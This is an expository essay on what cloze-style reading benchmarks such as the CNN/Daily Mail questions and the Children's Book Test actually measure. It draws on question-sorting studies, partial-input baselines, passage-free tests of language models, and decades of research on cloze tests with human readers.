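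The two readings are compatible for most questions. A network that links "bows out" to "won't be back" has learned something about English that the word distance baseline lacks, and this probably explains a good part of its lead. But it can apply that knowledge within a single sentence and then choose between close candidates by how often each is mentioned. To show that a network does more than this, a test would need questions whose answer is a rarely mentioned name and depends on several sentences.

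## How much reasoning do the news questions require?

Few questions in the news benchmark depend on several sentences. Chen and colleagues sorted 100 CNN questions by hand in 2016 and found only two that did. They also built a program that used simple clues, to test how well it could answer the questions with very little knowledge of language. Most later opinions about what the news questions test are based on these two exercises.

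### Eight clues

The program is the conventional classifier that scored 67.9% on CNN. For each candidate *e* it works out a list of clues f(e) and turns them into a score:

score(e) = θ · f(e)

Training adjusts the weights θ so that the right answer scores higher than every other candidate in the article. (The software they used, LambdaMART, replaces the weighted sum with many small decision trees, so the effect of one clue can depend on another.)

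The table lists the clues for Pell in the bicycle article, which has the sentence "Officer Pell carried the bicycle to Reyes from Harrow". The query is "Officer _____ returns bicycle to Reyes". The last column gives the program's accuracy on the CNN validation questions without the clue in that row. With all eight clues, its accuracy is 67.1%.

| Clue | For Pell | Accuracy without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
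| Does the candidate occur in the article? | Yes | 67.1 |
| Does it occur in the query? | No | 67.0 |
| How often does it occur in the article? | Once | 63.7 |
| Where does it first occur? | 15th word | 65.9 |
| Do the one or two words on either side of it match those beside the blank? | Yes, "officer" on the left | 60.5 |
| How far from it, on average, are the query's words (leaving out very common ones)? | "Officer" is 1 word away, "bicycle" 3, "Reyes" 5 | 65.4 |
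| Does it share a sentence with another name or a verb from the query? | Yes, with Reyes | 66.0 |
| Does it have the same grammatical link to some word as the blank has? | Yes, "officer" is attached to both | 65.6 |

Matching the neighbouring words matters most, followed by counting mentions. Checking whether a candidate occurs in the article cannot help, since every candidate does.

Removing the second clue lowers the score by only 0.1 points, even though skipping the names in the query raised the maximum frequency baseline by about six. Presumably the other clues make up for its absence. The clues seem to overlap in general, because the eight losses add up to only 15.6 points, while the program scores some 60 points above random choice. A small loss therefore doesn't mean that a clue is useless, only that the others can largely replace it.

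None of these clues involves knowing what a word means or combining information from different sentences. On CNN the program still beat every network in the paper that introduced the benchmark. On the *Daily Mail* it scored 68.3%, slightly below the Attentive Reader's 69.0%, so quoting only the CNN figure makes the result sound stronger than it is.

### Sorting a hundred questions

Chen and colleagues then drew 100 questions at random from the CNN validation set and sorted them into six types. They put any question that fitted more than one type into whichever is listed first here.

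1. *Exact match.* The words around the blank also surround a name in the article. One query begins "it's clear ent0 is leaning toward X", and the article has the same words with ent60 in the gap.
2. *Paraphrase.* Exactly one sentence of the article says the same thing in other words. The query is "X says he understands why ent0 won't play at his tournament". In the article, ent3 says that ent0 "called me personally" to tell him he would not be playing. The answer is ent3.
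3. *Partial clue.* No sentence says the same thing, but some overlap points to the answer. A query mentions "a tv movie based on ent2's book X". The article has a sentence in which ent2 insists that his ent11 "is not a religious book". There is no film in that sentence, but ent11 is evidently a book by ent2.
4. *Several sentences.* In one query, ent6 says of X that "he's doing a his-and-her duet all by himself". The article contains this remark word for word, and the sentence before it shows that "he" is ent17.
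5. *Coreference error.* The query about the rapper who cancels a show belongs here, because the software gave the same fraternity two codes.
6. *Ambiguous or very hard.* An example is the query about the plane crash caused by pilot error and snow. The expected answer is ent5, the first passenger the article names.

The table shows how many questions of each type the classifier and their neural network, the bilinear reader, answered correctly.

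| Type | Questions | Classifier | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Paraphrase | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| Partial clue | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Several sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Coreference error | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or very hard | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 66 | 74 |

They argue from this that in 73 of the 100 questions, those of the first three types, a program mostly has to find the single most relevant sentence and infer the answer from it. Another 25 questions are faulty or too hard even for people, which would keep any program from scoring much above 75%. The network already answers 70 of the other 75 correctly, so they see almost nothing left for a cleverer one to gain. When Chen and colleagues presented the work in August 2016, one slide read "We are almost done".

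### Is the ceiling really 75%?

The 25% estimate comes from 100 questions, so its standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 100), or 4.3 points. The true share of bad questions in CNN is probably between 17% and 34%. If nobody got a bad question right, the accuracy ceiling could be from 66% to 83%.

The classifier answered six of the 25 correctly and the network four. Some of these correct answers were luck, since a program can get the plane crash question right by picking the first passenger. Others suggest that the label was too harsh. The classifier correctly answered half of the questions with coreference errors, and a person could also guess the answer to the rapper question.

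If *s* is the share of bad questions and *g* the share of those that a program gets right anyway, the highest possible score is

ceiling = (1 − s) + g × s

If 25% of the questions are bad (s = 25%), the ceiling is 79% using the network's success rate on bad questions (16%) and 81% using the classifier's (24%). This may be why Chen and colleagues dismiss "the final 20%" of the questions in their introduction, although they counted 25 bad ones.

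So programs can score above 75% without contradiction. Five copies of their own network, voting together, scored 77.6% on the CNN test questions, and the revised Gated-Attention Reader of 2017 reached 77.9% as a single program. These scores narrow the estimate. If g is 24%, a score of 77.9% requires s to be 29% or less, which rules out the upper end of the range from the sample. At the lower end, s = 17%, the ceiling is about 87%, nine points above the best program's score. With s = 25%, the ceiling is only three points above it, or one point if programs are as unlucky as the network was.

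A second argument for the ceiling was that models with different designs were reaching similar scores. The talk listed seven with CNN scores between 72.9% and 74.4%. But BiDAF scored 76.9% a few months later, and the Gated-Attention Reader then gained another point. So the mid-2016 plateau was due at least as much to the models of the time as to the questions.

The sample also comes entirely from CNN. On the *Daily Mail* the best single model scored 80.9%, and with 53,182 test questions the sampling error is small. Either the *Daily Mail* set has fewer bad questions, or programs get more of the bad ones right. The newspaper's highlights stay closer to the wording of its articles, which would make both more likely, but nobody seems to have sorted a sample of its questions.

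### Who decided what people can answer

Chen and colleagues labelled the sample themselves. This hardly matters for the exact matches, because anyone can compare two strings of words. However, they also judged some questions too hard for people without testing them on other readers. They printed the file name and label of every question so that others could check, but no one seems to have published a second labelling of the 100.

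Other researchers soon treated the estimate as a measurement. Kadlec and colleagues cite the study for "human performance on this task". Trischler and colleagues cite it when they write that the strongest programs nearly match people on the news questions. Bajgar and colleagues are more careful ("have suggested"), but they blame anonymisation for the entire 17% of questions that are ambiguous or very hard. Hiding the names explains only some of these, since "Militants raid village in X" would have several good answers even with the names visible.

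In the one small experiment with people, Hahn and Keller (2017, *Modeling Task Effects in Human Reading with Neural Attention*) tracked the eye movements of 20 participants who each read 20 articles from the benchmark and answered a multiple-choice question about each. The ten who saw each question before the article, as programs do, got 89% right, while the ten who saw it only afterwards got 70%.

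These scores are weak evidence about the ceiling. The articles contained real names, and the example in the slides offers four choices instead of the usual 26 or so. There were also only twenty articles, and the slides do not give the selection method. Eye tracking showed that people who knew the question looked at only 34% of the words, against 50% for the others, and still answered better. In the example, the reader must name the state of the store whose random sample tested positive for *Listeria*, a dangerous bacterium, and a single sentence states that the sample came from a Michigan store. A reader looking for that sentence can skip most of the rest.

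### One sentence or several

Hermann and colleagues, however, had stated in 2015 that most of the queries need several sentences, and gave this as one reason for the parser's poor score. They gave no count. Only two of the 100 questions in Chen's sample needed several sentences, which makes a true share above about 7% unlikely and appears to refute their claim.

Part of the disagreement, though, is about what "need" means. In the Clarkson query, a reader has to link the article's first two sentences to be *sure* that the answer is Oisin Tymon, but the word "producer" in the second is enough to pick him from the candidate answers. Hermann and colleagues would presumably count this as a question about several sentences. The 2016 study's sorting rule would probably classify it as a partial clue, since that type comes earlier in its list of question types.

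The same goes for the television film. The sentence about the religious book makes ent11 a very good guess, but only something else in the article could confirm that the film is based on that book. If all 19 partial clues needed a second sentence for certainty, the count would rise from 2 to 21, and adding all 25 bad questions would bring it to 46. That is still short of a majority, although the sample is too small to rule one out. The 2015 claim could therefore hold only if every doubtful case were counted in its favor.

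Trischler and colleagues came closest to repeating the analysis. They adapted the six types and labelled 1,000 questions from each of two sets written by people. Their own set, NewsQA, uses CNN articles collected with Hermann's script. Its question writers saw only an article's headline and highlights, and had to ask something they would like to know. The other set, SQuAD, is about Wikipedia paragraphs. The figures are percentages.

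| Type | CNN cloze questions | NewsQA | SQuAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word matching | 13 | 32.7 | 39.8 |
| Paraphrase | 41 | 27.0 | 34.3 |
| Partial clue or inference | 19 | 13.2 | 8.6 |
| Several sentences | 2 | 20.7 | 11.9 |
| Coreference error | 8 | – | – |
| Ambiguous or no answer | 17 | 6.4 | 5.4 |

The two sets of types do not match exactly. "Word matching" is broader than "exact match" because it includes any question that a keyword search would probably answer. More importantly, Trischler and colleagues put a question that fitted two types into the harder one, whereas the 2016 study used the easier one. Their example of a question that draws on several sentences is "Where is Brittanee Drexel from?" One sentence mentions the mother of a student from Rochester, New York, and the next names the student. This is very similar to the Clarkson article, so some of the gap between 2%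 and 20.7% comes from this difference in classification.

The articles probably allow harder questions than the highlights produce. A curious reader may ask where someone comes from or why something happened, and the answer may be spread over the text. A highlight reports a main point of the story, which journalists tend to state in one sentence.

By 2017 some of the benchmark's makers had changed their view. Four of the seven people who made the news questions also helped make a new test, which Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) describe in *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*. They cite the 2016 study as evidence that most questions in tests of this kind can be answered from a single sentence. They also call a bias towards "shallowly salient" answers a serious limitation of the news benchmark, since a news story usually concerns one event and a few important names. For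 the new test, people wrote questions from a plot summary without seeing the book or film script, so that they couldn't base a question on one sentence of it. A program has to answer from the full text, which averages about 60,000 words and punctuation marks.

### What a paraphrase question tests

A question that can be answered from one sentence can still require understanding. In the tournament question, a reader has to see that the "me" whom ent0 called is the man speaking, and that he is probably running the tournament, because he is told who won't be playing and his event has a website. A child learning to read would get credit for these inferences. Trischler and colleagues describe the news questions as mostly *textual entailment*, which means judging whether one text follows from another, and this is a reasonable ability to want in a program.

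A right answer is poor evidence that the program recognized the paraphrase. The query has "says" right after the blank and the article has "said" right after ent3, which is a strong hint by itself. The classifier has no information about synonyms, yet it answered most of the paraphrase questions correctly, only seven fewer than the network. On the whole CNN test, the network scored 4.8 points higher than the classifier.

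The sample also shows that few questions can distinguish the two kinds of program. Of the 75 that people could answer, the classifier got 60 right from its eight clues, leaving 15 in every hundred on which a program could show an ability beyond using those clues. At that rate, a benchmark of 3,198 test questions has about 480 of them. That would be enough for a comparison, but nobody knows which questions they are.

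Chen and colleagues thought the questions were too simple and had too many errors to lead to much further progress, but were still valuable for training. A program that has learned to recognise paraphrases from several hundred thousand automatically generated examples might need far fewer hand-written ones to learn a harder reading task.

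## How much of the passage is needed to answer?

Sorting questions by hand, as Chen and colleagues did, is slow and depends on the sorter's judgement. A researcher can also remove the passage, retrain the program, and count how many questions it still answers correctly. Kaushik and Lipton did this in 2018 for five benchmarks, including the CNN questions and the Children's Book Test. They complained that researchers kept publishing benchmarks, and programs that did well on them, without reporting how well a program does when it ignores the query or the passage.

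### Removing half of the input

Kaushik and Lipton changed the data but not the programs. In the article about the stolen bicycle, for example, the query is "Officer _____ returns bicycle to Reyes" and the answer is Pell.

- In the question-only version, the program gets the real query. Instead of the article, it gets random words with the candidates scattered among them, so that it still has something to choose from.
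- In the passage-only version, it gets the real article, and the answer is still Pell, but the query comes from some other example, such as "_____ wins a third title in Madrid".

They trained and tested a new copy of the program on each version. A copy given only the question can learn which candidates suit a sentence, and a copy given only the passage can learn which names in an article tend to be answers.

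They used the Gated-Attention Reader, a key-value memory network and QANet, which was then one of the best programs on SQuAD. The memory network uses the five words around each mention of a candidate answer, like the one Hill and colleagues built. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Program | Questions | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
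| Gated-Attention Reader | CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| | Storybook names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| | Storybook nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| | Who did What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Key-value memory network | Storybook names | 35.0 | 29.1 | 24.1 |
| | Storybook nouns | 37.6 | 32.4 | 24.4 |
| | Storybook verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| | Storybook prepositions | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| QANet | SQuAD | 70.7 | 0.6 | 10.9 |

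On CNN, the Gated-Attention Reader loses 39.5 points without the query and more than 50 without the article. Kaushik and Lipton concluded that CNN "appears to be the most carefully designed" of the cloze benchmarks they tried.

The passage-only copy, which never sees the question, probably learned little more than to prefer names that come up often, perhaps with some preference for names near the beginning. It scored 38.3% on CNN, where always picking the most frequent name gets 33.2%. Hermann and colleagues got 39.4% from the version of their reader that gives every word of the article the same weight.

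The question-only score of 25.6% is harder to explain. The names are codes and there are about 25 candidates, so a sentence with a blank should give a program almost no information about the answer, and random guessing gets roughly 5%. Kaushik and Lipton do not say how often each candidate appears among the random words. If each appears as often as in the real article, the program could still pick a common one, and some of the 25.6% would come from the article.

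The question-only reader scored 50.6% on names in the storybooks, close to the 52.0% scored by people who saw only the query. The passage added 24.3 points for the reader and 29.6 for people. (Kaushik and Lipton's table gives the reader's loss as 17.5 points, which doesn't match the accuracies next to it.) On nouns, the passage added 16.7 points for the reader and 17.2 for people. The name and noun questions therefore depend on the passage, but a program can answer half of them without it. Kaushik and Lipton point out that their question-only reader beats 16 of the 19 scores on names that Hill and colleagues reported. Two of the other three are human scores, so only one program from 2015 did better, and many of the programs the question-only reader beat had the whole passage.

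For verbs and prepositions, the memory network scored higher without the passage. The 1.7-point difference on prepositions could easily be chance, since each score has a standard error of about one point, but the 3.2-point difference on verbs is less likely to be. A program that has the passage can always learn to ignore it, so a lower score with the passage suggests a problem in the program or its training. Similarly, on one task in bAbI, a set of tasks with stories generated from templates, the same network got 39% with the right questions and 60% with random ones.

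### Only the last sentence

Kaushik and Lipton also tested how much of the storybook passage matters. They used a version of the memory network that stores whole sentences and gave it either all twenty sentences or only the last.

| Missing word | All twenty sentences | Last sentence only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named entity | 22.6 | 22.8 |
| Common noun | 31.6 | 24.8 |
| Verb | 48.8 | 45.0 |
| Preposition | 34.1 | 37.9 |

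Their abstract says that only the last sentence is needed for comparably accurate prediction, though they later limit this claim to "some models". Even the narrower claim is too strong, because the network lost 6.8 points on nouns and 3.8 on verbs when given only the last sentence.

The bigger problem is that the program got only 22.6% of the names right even with the full passage, while choosing the candidate that occurs most often in the passage gets 33.5%. Hill and colleagues' own network of this type got 31.8%, and the Gated-Attention Reader got 74.9%. A program that makes so little use of twenty sentences will lose little accuracy when nineteen are removed, so this result is very weak evidence about what the questions require.

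The question about Esther and the exaggerating Mr. _____ is a good counterexample. The last sentence of its passage is "Esther felt relieved." The name Baxter occurs once, five sentences earlier, and his warning to her is at the beginning. Reading only the last sentence would help no more than reading none of the passage.

Hill and colleagues gave people either the whole passage or none of it, so the human scores show that the passage matters but not how many of its sentences are needed. A better experiment would give a strong reading model the last one, five, ten and twenty sentences and see where its score stops rising. Kaushik and Lipton had such a model but did not report this test with it.

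### What a score without the passage tells us

The 50.6% on names comes from a separate, question-only copy of the Gated-Attention Reader, which could learn only from the query. The full reader may have learned to use the story even where the query would have been enough, so the score does not show that this reader answers half of the questions without using the story.

Suppose the full reader gets a share F of the questions right and the question-only copy gets N. Then the share that the full reader gets right and the copy gets wrong is

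at least F − N, and at most the smaller of F and 1 − N

That is between 24.3% and 49.4% of the questions for storybook names, and between 52.2% and 74.4% for CNN. Even these figures show only where the two programs' answers differ, not how the full reader found its answers.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this directly on a different task. In SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, a program has to decide whether the first sentence makes the second true, makes it false, or leaves it open. The language model RoBERTa got 70% right when it saw only one of the two sentences and 91% when it saw both. Srikanth and Rudinger then took questions that a shortcut had answered correctly and rewrote the first sentence so that the right answer changed. For example, the second sentence "A little girl is riding her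 ox in a desert" was false when the first sentence had her walking an ox in a green field, and became true when they rewrote the first sentence to put her on an ox in the Sahara.

A program that relied on the second sentence alone would keep its old answer and get every rewritten question wrong. The full RoBERTa model got about 73% of the 300 rewritten SNLI questions right, and about 75% of another 300 from a related task. It did badly on one kind of change, from "open" to "true", getting 42% right. So the model had learned to use both sentences most of the time, from data that didn't require it to.

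The same method would work on a cloze question. One could rewrite the story of the borrowed bicycle so that Omar lends his bicycle to Dana, and leave the query, "_____ lost a borrowed bicycle at the lake", unchanged. A program that uses the story should then change its answer.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, did this without rewriting anything. They replaced the passage with a random one from another question and checked whether the program changed its answer. The test needs a benchmark that allows "no answer" as a reply, such as the second version of SQuAD. On that benchmark, the twelve models they tested changed their answers 97.6% to 99.5% of the time. Elazar and colleagues warn that a program that only matches words can also pass, because a random passage shares few words with the question. A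 reader that uses local matching on CNN would probably pass for the same reason.

### Passing the test by matching words

A low score without the passage can mislead too. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a version of SNLI to show this. They put one code letter in the first sentence of each pair (A, C or E) and another in the second (B, D or F), and together the two letters give away the answer:

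| | B | D | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A** | true | open | false |
| **C** | false | true | open |
| **E** | open | false | true |

Every row and column of the table contains each answer once, so a letter doesn't help a program that sees only one sentence. With both sentences, the program can get every answer right by looking up the two letters and ignoring the words.

They found a milder case in the real SNLI. A model that saw only the second sentence got 70.1% right. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, even though the noun often has no sensible connection to the answer. For example, the word "camera" helped the model classify "The young boy is crying" as false, apparently because children looking at a camera in the training examples are usually smiling.

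Feng and colleagues cite Kaushik and Lipton's approval of SQuAD as an example of reading too much into a low score. The objection applies at least as well to CNN, because local matching uses the query and the article together. In the Clarkson question, the query alone doesn't show which code follows "producer" in the article, and the article alone doesn't show that "producer" matters. The query-only and passage-only tests therefore miss the shortcut, although a window of five words is enough to use it. The classifier with eight simple clues, most of which compare the query with the article in a similar way, got 67.9% on CNN, almost 30 points more than the passage-only reader.

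Kaushik and Lipton's result for CNN is therefore good evidence that the dataset's answers depend on the passage, but it doesn't show how hard the passage is to use.

### Needing the passage and needing much of it

This also explains how CNN can do so well in Kaushik and Lipton's tests even though Chen and colleagues found that a single sentence is usually enough to answer. The reader needs the article because the answer appears only there, but once it has the right sentence, it can often ignore the rest. Test articles average 716 tokens, so a 25-token sentence would be about 3.5% of the text.

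A program still has to search the whole article to find the right sentence, but searching is much easier than combining information from different sentences. It can score each mention of a name separately, as BiDAF did with its 19-word windows, and choose the name with the highest total.

If the questions often required a reader to combine distant parts of an article, long articles should be much harder than short ones. When Hermann and colleagues plotted accuracy against article length for their attention readers, accuracy fell only slightly as the articles got longer, and in the cumulative figures the effect became negligible at about 500 tokens. They also wrote that most questions were significantly harder than their printed examples, which they had chosen for being short, but their plots give little support to that claim, at least for programs.

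Programs hardly need the long passage to answer storybook questions about verbs, so a passage's length doesn't show how much reading a program does. The number of points a program loses without the passage doesn't show this either, because questions that depend on one sentence and questions that depend on ten both become unanswerable.

Kaushik and Lipton wrote that many new designs were said to work by matching queries with passages better, but that without question-only and passage-only scores, nobody can tell whether a program has only become better at guessing from the passage. They also thought that incentives discouraged reporting such scores, because a benchmark that looks easy is harder to publish and reviewers who want novel designs may prefer a good story about a program to a careful test of it.

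### When the program already knows the answer

In 2018, a program that was given only the questions learned almost entirely from the benchmark's own training questions, apart from word vectors that came from other text. A high score meant that the answers could be predicted from the questions alone. Today's language models need no training on the benchmark, so a researcher can just ask the questions without the passages. The score then also reflects general knowledge the model learned from other text and any parts of the test it memorized.

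In 2018, QANet scored 0.6% on SQuAD when it had to select its answers from a jumble of words instead of a real passage, so the benchmark seemed to depend entirely on its passages. In 2026, Cohen and colleagues asked the same questions without passages, and an ordinary language model with three billion parameters, small by current standards, scored 39.7%. The two tests are not quite alike, since only QANet had to select its answers from supplied words, but SQuAD no longer depends entirely on its passages.

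Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, tested eleven language models on RACE, a set of four-choice questions from English exams for Chinese schoolchildren. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, got 96.3% with the passage and 67.4% without it. The other ten got 47% to 56% without the passage, while random guessing would get 25%. These figures come from 380 questions, so the scores without the passage have standard errors of about 2.5 points.

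Part of a score like 67.4% is luck. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its score is

N = k + (1 − k) / 4

which gives k = 57% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. "Knows" is too strong a word here, because the choices themselves can give hints, and a model may recognise the one that sounds like an exam answer. Eltahir and colleagues had also told the models to answer directly, with the lengthy reasoning that many of them can do switched off or kept to a minimum, so the scores could have been higher.

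Using new texts only partly prevents models from answering without the passage. For *OKBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write four-choice questions from the previous day's news, with CNN among the sources. On 2,350 questions from March 2025, the smallest models in three families got 27% to 31% without the article, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the largest got 54% to 57%. With the article, most models above a certain size got 90% to 95%.

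Larger models did better on news they couldn't have seen partly because new articles often continue old stories. Some questions weren't about news. Li and colleagues list one that asks when the boxer George Foreman was born, with the choices 1949, 1974, 2009 and 2011. Anyone who knows that he was boxing in the 1970s can answer it without the article. The model that wrote the questions produced this one despite instructions to ask only questions that could be answered from the article.

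Some researchers now use the passage-free test as a filter. For *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over long documents, three models tried all 1,604 questions without the documents, and its makers discarded the 190 that the models could answer from what they already knew. Eltahir and colleagues dropped every question that at least two of three models answered correctly without the passage. On QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts, this removed 49.7% of 3,972 questions. Blind guessing would have removed

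3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ ≈ 15.6%

On RACE the same rule would have removed 64.4%, leaving too few questions per passage for their purpose, so they kept RACE whole.

The three models used for such a filter do badly without the passage on the questions that remain, so their scores are weak evidence that those questions require it. A model that had no part in the filtering gives a fairer check. Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered 33% of the remaining QuALITY questions correctly without the text, somewhat above chance. A more knowledgeable model would probably score higher, so a benchmark that passes this check now may fail it with next year's models.

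## Do cloze tests measure comprehension in people?

Education researchers were arguing about cloze tests long before the tests were given to programs. Their main dispute, which also arises with the news questions, is whether a reader can fill a blank using only the sentence that contains it. Unlike the researchers of 2015, they could give the same readers other tests and compare the scores.

### Making and marking a classroom test

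The usual method today is still close to Taylor's. According to Špetla and Foltýnek, a tester takes a passage of about 300 words and removes every fifth, seventh or twelfth word from a random starting point, often leaving the first and last sentences whole to orient readers. This is called *mechanical deletion*. In *rational deletion*, the tester chooses which words to remove, for example only nouns, or only words that depend on an earlier sentence.

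With every fifth word removed, the story of the borrowed bicycle becomes:

> Dana Wood lent her _____ to Omar Reyes on _____. He rode it to _____ lake, and a thief _____ it while he swam.

Readers need very different information to fill these four blanks. To restore "bicycle", a reader has to look at the next sentence, where Omar rides it. Nobody can recover "Monday". The neighbouring words are enough for "the" and very nearly enough for "took". If the deletions start one word later, the missing words are "to", "He", "lake" and "it", so the same story gives a different test.

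Scores also depend on how the answers are marked. A careful reader might write "bike", "Friday", "the" and "stole", which scores one out of four if only the exact word counts and four if any word that fits counts. Exact marking works almost as well for native speakers and takes less effort, but it can make the test too hard for language learners. In *The Cloze Procedure and Intersentential Comprehension in College-Level German*, Markham (1988) marked the same answers both ways, and one group of students averaged 34.0% with exact marking and 62.5% with acceptable words counted. In a more elaborate scheme called clozentropy, native speakers take the test first, and each possible answer is weighted by how many of them chose it. The cloze benchmarks for programs use exact marking, so "remarked" is wrong where the story has "said".

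Some testers also give readers words to choose from. In 1977 Ozete had readers choose between the right word and another word picked from the passage using a table of random numbers. The candidate lists in the Children's Book Test are filled in much the same way.

### What the scores correlate with

To check whether a test measures comprehension, researchers usually give the same people an established comprehension test and calculate the correlation, *r*, between the two sets of scores. It is 1 when the scores rise together perfectly and 0 when they have no such relation. McKamey reports that early studies of native speakers found correlations of 0.54 to 0.95 between cloze and comprehension scores. Cloze scores did about as well at Taylor's original use, ranking texts by difficulty, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.96 against other measures of readability.

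These are good numbers, but cloze scores correlate with nearly every other language test as well. Oller and Conrad in 1971 and Hinofotis in 1980 compared learners' cloze scores with several tests:

| Other test | Oller and Conrad | Hinofotis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading comprehension | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Dictation | 0.82 | – |
| Listening comprehension | – | 0.71 |
| Grammar | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Vocabulary | 0.59 | 0.59 |

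Cloze scores predict dictation scores as well as they predict reading comprehension scores, so these correlations don't show that the cloze test measures comprehension in particular. Oller and Conrad thought it measured general language proficiency instead. McKamey thinks it more likely that nobody fully understands what it measures. The correlations also vary across studies. Chapelle and Abraham (1990) note that later studies did not consistently find a correlation with listening, and *Do Cloze Tests Work?* (Brown, 2002) lists correlations with other tests ranging from 0.06 to 0.91.

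Cloze scores also correlate with abilities beyond language. Taylor found that the cloze scores of Air Force trainees correlated strongly with their scores on an intelligence test. *Cloze Test Performance and Cognitive Abilities*, a 2025 meta-analysis, pools 89 studies with 37,912 participants. The average correlation is 0.54 with abilities that rest on learned knowledge, 0.48 with the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and 0.61 with general intelligence. It recommends treating the cloze test as a format, like multiple choice, that a tester can adapt to measure various abilities.

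In her own study, McKamey gave 48 learners of English a cloze test with chosen deletions and eight other tests. Grammar and reading scores predicted the cloze score well, but nonverbal reasoning and the ability to complete unfinished pictures did not. This counts against Taylor's analogy with the broken circle. The reasoning result also conflicts with the meta-analysis, but 48 people are too few to outweigh it.

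### Scrambled sentences

In 1971 John Carroll argued that cloze scores depend on the immediate context, and that people could fill blanks even in meaningless text as long as the grammatical cues were there. If he was right, the order of the sentences should hardly affect scores. Researchers tested this by shuffling the sentences in passages and comparing the scores with those on the originals.

In 1977, Chihara, Oller, Weaver and Chavez-Oller tested readers on two passages, one missing every sixth word and the other every seventh, with the sentences either in order or scrambled. Both native speakers and learners of English found the scrambled versions harder, and the researchers concluded that cloze tests are "sensitive to discourse constraints ranging across sentences". Shanahan, Kamil and Tobin ran a similar experiment with native speakers in 1982 and found no significant difference between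 the ordered and scrambled versions.

The two teams scrambled their texts differently, and Markham describes problems with both methods. Chihara's team turned the passage into a numbered list of sentences, which changed how the test looked and how the blanks were spaced. A blank at the end of one sentence sometimes came just before a blank at the start of the next. The lower scores may therefore have had causes other than the lost connections. Some earlier experiments cut the text into pieces of 10 to 50 words regardless of where sentences ended, which damages the sentences as well.

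Shanahan's team lengthened or shortened every sentence to a multiple of five words before deleting every fifth word, so the same words were blank whatever order the sentences were in. William Henk objected that this rewriting probably disturbed the links between the sentences. If the unscrambled version had already lost some of those links, scrambling had fewer left to break.

Markham tried to avoid both problems. He used two German stories, one about giants and dwarfs and one about a camel, and removed every eighth word. In the scrambled versions he let the gap between blanks vary from seven to nine words to keep the sentences and blanks unchanged. He also moved five sentences from each story into the other, where the surrounding text could not help readers fill the blanks. His 124 participants were university students of German, from beginners to near-native and native speakers. The table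 gives the average percentage of blanks they filled correctly.

| Blanks counted | Version | Exact word | Any acceptable word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole passage | In order | 34.0 | 62.5 |
| | Scrambled | 31.0 | 59.7 |
| Five sentences only | In their own story, in order | 23.9 | 46.9 |
| | In their own story, scrambled | 22.6 | 47.0 |
| | In the other story | 21.5 | 46.1 |

None of the differences between versions is statistically significant, and Markham concluded that mechanical cloze tests are primarily sentence-level tasks. But scrambling lowered scores by about 3 points, and his analysis implies a standard error of about 2 points for exact marking, so the true loss could be anything from nothing to about 7 points. That rules out a large effect but not a modest one. About half of the students were beginners, who filled fewer than 20% of the blanks with the exact word and may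 have struggled even with single sentences.

Scrambling is also a weaker test than it appears, because all the sentences are still there. A reader who learns from the ninth sentence that the story is about a camel can use that to fill a blank in the second. Moving sentences into another story prevents this, and it lowered the scores of Markham's students by at most 2.4 points, again within the range of chance.

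An experiment in Alderson's *A Study of the Cloze Procedure with Native and Non-native Speakers* (1978) has a similar weakness. Alderson gave 360 teenage native speakers and 360 adult learners tests made from three texts, with every sixth, eighth, tenth or twelfth word missing. Some words were missing from more than one version. The twelfth word, for instance, was blank in both the every-sixth and the every-twelfth test, but it had five intact words on each side in one and eleven in the other. The extra words did not make the missing ones easier to guess, and Alderson suggested that the cloze test is "essentially sentence-bound". But readers had the rest of the text in both versions, though with more words missing in one, so they could have been using distant sentences in both.

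Kintsch and Yarbrough's 1982 experiment is more telling than the scrambling results because it measured comprehension separately. It tested whether a familiar rhetorical pattern, such as a comparison of two things, helps readers understand a text as a whole. Kintsch and Rawson call a text's overall organisation its macrostructure, as distinct from its statements and the links between them. Readers of the well-organised versions did better on questions about the topic and main points than readers of the same content in a less familiar arrangement, but their cloze scores were no better. When scrambling leaves cloze scores unchanged, readers may have understood the scrambled text well enough. In this experiment, the cloze test failed to detect a measured difference in understanding.

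Most published studies still support the test. Špetla and Foltýnek found at least 16 that examined whether people's answers depend on other sentences, and all but three concluded that they do. This count probably overstates the support, since the review mainly covers papers cited at least five times. McKamey cites two more negative results from the early 1980s, by Kibby and by Shanahan and Kamil. In *The Effect of Intersentential Constraints on Cloze Test Performance*, a 1987 thesis with schoolchildren and adults, sentence order mattered in only two of twelve versions. If order never mattered and each version had a 5% chance of a false positive, there would still be two or more false positives about one time in eight.

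Counting studies for and against also doesn't show how large the effect is. If one blank in ten required information from another sentence, a large enough experiment would show that the test is sensitive to context beyond the sentence, but it would still be mostly a test of single sentences.

### Choosing the blanks

Many of the blanks in a mechanical test are easy because the most common words in English are grammatical ones like "the" and "to", which a reader can usually restore from the same clause. Alderson and Bachman both proposed deliberately choosing which words to delete.

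In 1982 Bachman gave two groups of foreign students entering the University of Illinois a passage with deliberately chosen blanks. Some blanks depended on grammar and others on connections between sentences. A statistical model with one general ability and three more specific ones fitted the answers best, and he concluded that such a test can measure both kinds of skill. His 1985 study supported this conclusion. McKamey points out that Bachman alone decided what information readers needed to fill each blank. Chen and colleagues' labels for their 100 CNN questions have the same weakness.

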